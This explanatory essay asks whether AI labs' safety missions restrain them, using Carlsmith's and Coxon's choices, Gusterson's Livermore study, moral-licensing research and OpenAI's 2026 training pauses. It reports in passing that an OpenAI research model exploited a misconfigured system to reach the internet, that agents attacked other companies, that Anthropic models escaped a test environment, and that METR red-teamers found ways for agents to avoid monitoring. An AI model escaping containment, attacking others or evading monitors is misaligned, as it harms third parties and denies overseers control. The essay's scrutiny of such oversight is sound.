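Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work. In November 2025 he left to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, and he later became one of the constitution's two lead authors. Shortly before he started, he explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which includes much of what the mission statements leave out.

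He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and said Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He didn't believe that AI's medical and economic benefits justified the present risk of building superintelligence. He thought even selfish people who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers improved their understanding of safety.

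The only justification he found viable was that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He added that people can abuse this argument, for example when they just want to be involved.

He joined because he thought Anthropic did more good than harm, and that he might help more from inside. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. He recognised that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead, since some might be working on safety elsewhere. He was also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

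Readers asked Carlsmith why he was accepting shares in Anthropic. He replied that they were worth too much to refuse casually, because he could give money away and because he cared about his own security and family. He admitted that owning them meant a decision in favour of safety might cost him money, and said he would keep the question under review. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions, but a reader pointed out that people aren't always aware of what influences them.

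Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*).

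The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. This criticism is more troubling than a charge of fakery because sincere, skilled people could do the work and still fail.

Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising, which people often suspect of extinction warnings because they make the product sound powerful. He could still be wrong about the risk, and as a pretraining researcher he may not have known everything about the company's safety plans.

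Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He named none of them, so outsiders can't check the claim. Hubinger has publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, which gives it some support.

Carlsmith and Coxon both think that AI could destroy humanity and that companies are not handling the danger adequately, so describing the work as a mission evidently didn't hide the risk from either of them. They disagree mainly about whether a worried person does more good by staying in the industry or by leaving it. Carlsmith stays because of the calculated bet, and he explicitly rejects the claim that cures are worth the risk today. The promise of cures may therefore persuade the public more than it persuades safety researchers.

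### What happened at a nuclear weapons laboratory?

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, wanted to know how thoughtful people could spend their careers designing nuclear weapons. For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he did about two years of fieldwork around the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. He couldn't observe the secret work, but he lived in the town, joined in its social life, and interviewed both weapons scientists and the activists who protested against them.

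Many of the scientists Gusterson studied were liberals, and some had opposed the Vietnam War. They shared a belief, which Gusterson calls the laboratory's central axiom, that they designed nuclear weapons to deter war, so that nobody would ever use them. Many had taken the job for the interesting physics and the working conditions, and became surer of the moral case for the work after they arrived. Gusterson argues that security checks, secrecy and nuclear tests worked like initiation rites and gradually turned newcomers into confident insiders.

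Anthropic's bet is very similar to that of the nuclear weapons scientists Gusterson studied. Both groups build something dangerous because they believe the world is safer if they have it first. Gusterson's work suggests that this belief can sustain a dangerous project for decades without anyone being cruel or dishonest. It also suggests that sincerity is weak evidence that a project is safe, because the scientists would have been sincere whether or not deterrence worked.

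The Livermore laboratory stayed open after the Cold War, although the Soviet threat that had justified its work was gone. When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, the laboratory's scientists started working to keep existing weapons reliable without tests. This may have been justified, since other countries still had nuclear weapons. But an institution with skilled staff and a large budget can usually find a new reason to continue.

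Gusterson's study helps explain how AI researchers might come to feel comfortable with their work, but it is weak evidence on whether a mission makes them reckless, because he studied one laboratory and couldn't compare it with a similar one that had no moral purpose. Livermore also differs from AI companies in important ways. Its scientists worked for the government and expected that nobody would use their weapons in war, while AI companies sell their products to the public and give staff shares. Many AI researchers also talk openly about the chance that their own work will end in disaster, which Livermore's axiom gave its scientists little reason to do.

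### Does feeling virtuous make people behave worse?

In psychology, moral licensing is the idea that people who feel they have been good allow themselves to be less good afterwards. If the effect were strong, a company that told its staff every day that they were saving the world might make them careless.

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then invited them to give up to $10 to charity. Students who used flattering words gave an average of $1.07, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral words and $5.30 for those who used unflattering ones.

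The differences are large, but each group had only about 15 people. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to reproduce the study's findings, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. Together, their three attempts had 26 times as many participants as the original experiment.

In 2015, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, which means that if you picked at random one person who had been made to feel virtuous and one who had not, the first would behave worse about 59 per cent of the time. If there were no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had left out some of the weaker results.

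Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed those studies to correct for this bias. One method reduced the effect to 0.18 standard deviations, or about 55 per cent in the same comparison. Another reduced it to −0.05, effectively zero. Moral licensing may be real, but its effect is probably small.

Sometimes feeling virtuous makes people behave better. Conway and Peetz (2012), also using small experiments, found that people who recalled a recent good deed became less helpful, while those who recalled one from the distant past became more helpful, apparently because the older memory reminded them of the kind of person they were. A company's mission is more like a lasting identity than a single good deed, so this finding suggests that a mission could encourage good behaviour.

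The evidence closest to a workplace comes from the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni (2017), who hired more than 3,000 people for a short online job and told some of them about charitable donations connected with the work. About 20 per cent more workers shirked when the employer gave to charity. Even this result transfers poorly to AI labs, because temporary workers who cheat on a small task risk almost nothing, while a lab's decisions about training involve many people, large sums of money and months of discussion. Competition and money explain much better than moral licensing why a lab might hurry.

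### Did OpenAI stop when it said it would?

The labs' conduct is better evidence than experiments on students. If a mission restrains a company, we should expect the company to say in advance when it will stop, accept real losses when it does, let outsiders check its work and tolerate employees who object. OpenAI's record for 2026 offers evidence on all four.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, set a "Critical" level for cyberattacks before the company needed one. A model reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release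 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

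This is the best evidence from 2026 that a written commitment can restrain a lab, because OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out the danger. But the limit concerned cyberattacks, and the company has published no comparable figure for the risk of extinction. OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. A release within five weeks doesn't break the framework, which allows development to continue with adequate safeguards, but it does mean the delay was short.

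Anthropic's staff have been reluctant to name such a level. Readers of Carlsmith's post asked when the company should drop out of the race, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works there. In it, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, declined to name a capability at which he would stop. He said he would want no part of a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of having that goal. If he was unsure of the model's goals, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act or they would just laugh and carry on.

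That is a sensible way to think about influence, but it has a serious gap as a rule for stopping. A company could decide that nobody would follow its example if it stopped, and so continue however dangerous its model seemed.

### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. This time it stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had exploited a badly configured system to gain limited access to the internet. The company resumed after tightening security and barring frontier models from the internet during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (KSL dates the model's escape to 2 September, which looks like a misprint for 20 September.)

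The first pause lasted two weeks and the second about 11 days, and neither stopped all of the company's work. OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that expense is separate from the pause. The most informative figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Because this expense is ongoing, it is better evidence of commitment than a single pause.

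In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Siddiqui explains that the company was short of computing power because so many people were using Astra, so this apparent sacrifice had nothing to do with safety.

Even real sacrifices don't prove that the mission motivated them. Airlines have no mission to save humanity, but they ground faulty planes because crashes are bad for business. OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, so it had ordinary reasons to pause, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had made them more urgent. Anthropic's models had also broken out of a test environment that summer, and both companies paused some evaluations, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about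 the dangers of AI development*. A long pause by a leading lab that had suffered no accident would be much stronger evidence that its mission mattered.

The second pause also shows that the first did not solve the problem. In August OpenAI announced stronger barriers between its models and the internet, but in September a model still got past the company's defences. OpenAI responded in November by describing a stricter safeguard, a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

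### Can outsiders check?

OpenAI allowed two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, to spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

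That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that its monitoring had focused especially on frontier training runs of this kind. The two accounts may describe different systems or periods. But without the outside researchers, the public would have had only the company's account.

OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders deep access and letting them publish embarrassing findings. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL. In August, the company had mentioned only Hugging Face and four unnamed services.

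These checks are limited because METR can report a problem but can't order OpenAI to stop training, and a company can choose which evaluators to admit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, said that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence like those used in the nuclear industry, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI would also still be judging its own safety case, whereas in the nuclear industry an outside regulator can reject one.

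### What happens to staff who object?

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

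The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company worried about security has good reasons to control sensitive information, even when safety researchers are the ones sharing it. But these researchers were in contact with the evaluators whose critical report appeared two weeks later. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell outsiders, which would make outside checks less useful. OpenAI could reduce this harm by letting someone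 independent review the dismissals and publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

Anthropic seems to allow more public disagreement. Hubinger endorsed much of Coxon's warning while still working there. Carlsmith and the company agreed that he could speak for himself without its approval, except when publishing writing about his work there. He worried that informal pressure might still affect what he said.

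But a company can let its staff speak freely and then ignore them. Livermore employed scientists with a wide range of political views, and they went on designing weapons. Staff objections would be more impressive if they changed a decision about what to train or release. There is a hint of this at OpenAI, where Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in the days after Coxon resigned. Siddiqui connects the two events, though OpenAI's own security problems were also a reason to consider a pause.

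### Would the labs stop if their rivals did?

The calculated bet depends on powerful AI "coming regardless". A company that sincerely makes this argument should be glad if that stopped being true, and should work to make it stop being true even when the company is ahead of its competitors.

Carlsmith accepts this. He wants governments and companies to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand much better how to build it safely, and he thinks Anthropic should be ready to support such an effort. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors say they would continue regardless. One reader replied that many of Anthropic's staff seemed to share these views, but the company's lobbying didn't seem to reflect them.

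A company's lobbying shows which rules it wants when few people are watching. Amodei's call for a slower pace and the Altman–Brockman proposal for limits on AI's abilities are progress, but neither has yet produced an agreement that binds the companies. No lab has therefore had to choose between trusting its rivals to comply and protecting its own lead.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar choice in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not build an atomic bomb first. Rotblat left, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed to finish the bomb.
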